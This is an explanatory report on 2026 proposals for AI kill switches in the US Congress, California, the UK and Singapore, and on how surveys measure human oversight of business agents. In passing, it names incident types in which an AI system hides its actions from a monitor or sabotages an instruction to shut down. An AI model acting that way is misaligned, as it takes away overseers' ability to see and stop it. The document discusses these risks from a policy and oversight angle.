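Congress has three main proposals on stopping AI, and none had become law by early December 2026. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

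The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer an AI system to others if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and the computing used to develop it cost more than $100 million. A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security.

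After such an incident, the department could order measures in proportion to the danger, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practical, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The company could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

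The bill defines some incidents by their harm, such as at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Others count however little harm they cause, including an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor or sabotaging an instruction to shut down. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether it would cover the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

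A shop that only uses agents would have no duties under the bill, but it could lose them if the government stops the model they run on. The bill would require the department to consider measures short of a shutdown, including moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model, but it doesn't guarantee that customers would get either. In ITPro, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises companies to list the processes that depend on each model and plan how to keep them going. The shop's plan could be as simple as having staff answer a shared inbox and follow a written refund policy.

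The AI Emergency Button Act would also require developers of advanced models to build in a kill switch, but the companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected because the mandate was too open-ended and could affect search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay. The Senate did not vote on the bill itself. Eight days later, Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House.

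The Stop Rogue AI Act is more relevant to businesses that use agents. According to ITPro, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and best practices for controlling agents. Josh Gottheimer, one of its supporters, complains that nobody can see the agents running in company networks or verify who built them. The surveys of registers and identities found roughly the same. A company with no legal duty to follow the standards could still use them, for instance as terms in contracts with suppliers.

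The AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the term ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and he will be in the House leadership. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but calls the timing of any law uncertain. President Trump favours self-policing, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes, and the accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary. One security executive also told IT Brew that a universal switch would be nearly impossible to build today.

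### California, the UK and Singapore

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may act faster than Congress. California has used an executive order, which a governor can issue without waiting for the legislature. These orders direct state agencies and generally can't create new duties for private companies by themselves, but they may affect companies that sell to the state if agencies change what they require of suppliers.

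Congress could also limit how states regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules would.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says companies should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. This remains advice because the government rejected an amendment that would have provided for a kill switch.

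Singapore's guidance is also voluntary, but it gives a business using agents more practical detail than any of the US bills. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, asks companies to set checkpoints where an agent needs a person's approval. It suggests checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and when an agent behaves unusually. Users can add their own, like the shop's €500 purchase limit.

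The framework also recommends that approval requests be short and clear, and that companies train people to recognise common failures and regularly check whether human oversight works. Under the framework, minor alerts can wait for a later review, while a serious alert halts the agent until a person has examined it. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to step in, but doesn't specify when an agent should ask for approval. Singapore's checkpoints help fill that gap, though the framework sets no penalty for companies that ignore them.

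### Duties that the surveys don't measure

A low survey figure doesn't show that companies are breaking the law, because the figures correspond only loosely to these duties and most of the respondents' agents aren't used for purposes the EU classes as high-risk.

| Duty or recommendation | Where it comes from | Nearest survey figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the system in a safe state | Article 14 | 6% to 65% can stop an agent or cut off its access | Unfinished payments, queued messages and scheduled jobs |
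| Monitor the system in use | Articles 14 and 26 | 52% monitor most or all agents live (EY) | Whether anyone responds to what the monitoring finds |
| Keep logs for six months | Article 26 | One in eight can fully reconstruct actions from 30 days ago (Gravitee) | The other five months |
| Require approval at checkpoints | Singapore | 70% let agents act without human sign-off (Zorz) | Whether those actions needed approval |
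| Understand the system and resist automation bias | Article 14 | None | |
| Give overseers competence, training and authority | Article 26 | None | |
| Check that human approval works | Singapore | None | |

The surveys mostly cover software and access rights, which a technology leader can report on. They don't test whether the person using the dashboard understands the agent, although the experiments found that reviewers made many errors in doing so. A company could meet every technical duty in the table and still have a manager who approves half of the unsafe requests. Planting errors for managers to catch would measure this better than another questionnaire.

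Authority is also hard to measure by survey. An employee may have the stop button on her screen but expect trouble if she halts the agents on a busy Saturday. Her boss, if asked, would probably say she is allowed to use it. Asking her when she last used it and what happened to her afterwards would be more informative.

None of the surveys covers escalation from an agent to its manager either. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) is about incidents that reach a company's top executives. It has no data on how many questions agents send to managers, how long the agents wait, or what they do when nobody answers. Most companies with an escalation path could work this out from their own records, since the harness can log when each question goes out and when the reply arrives.
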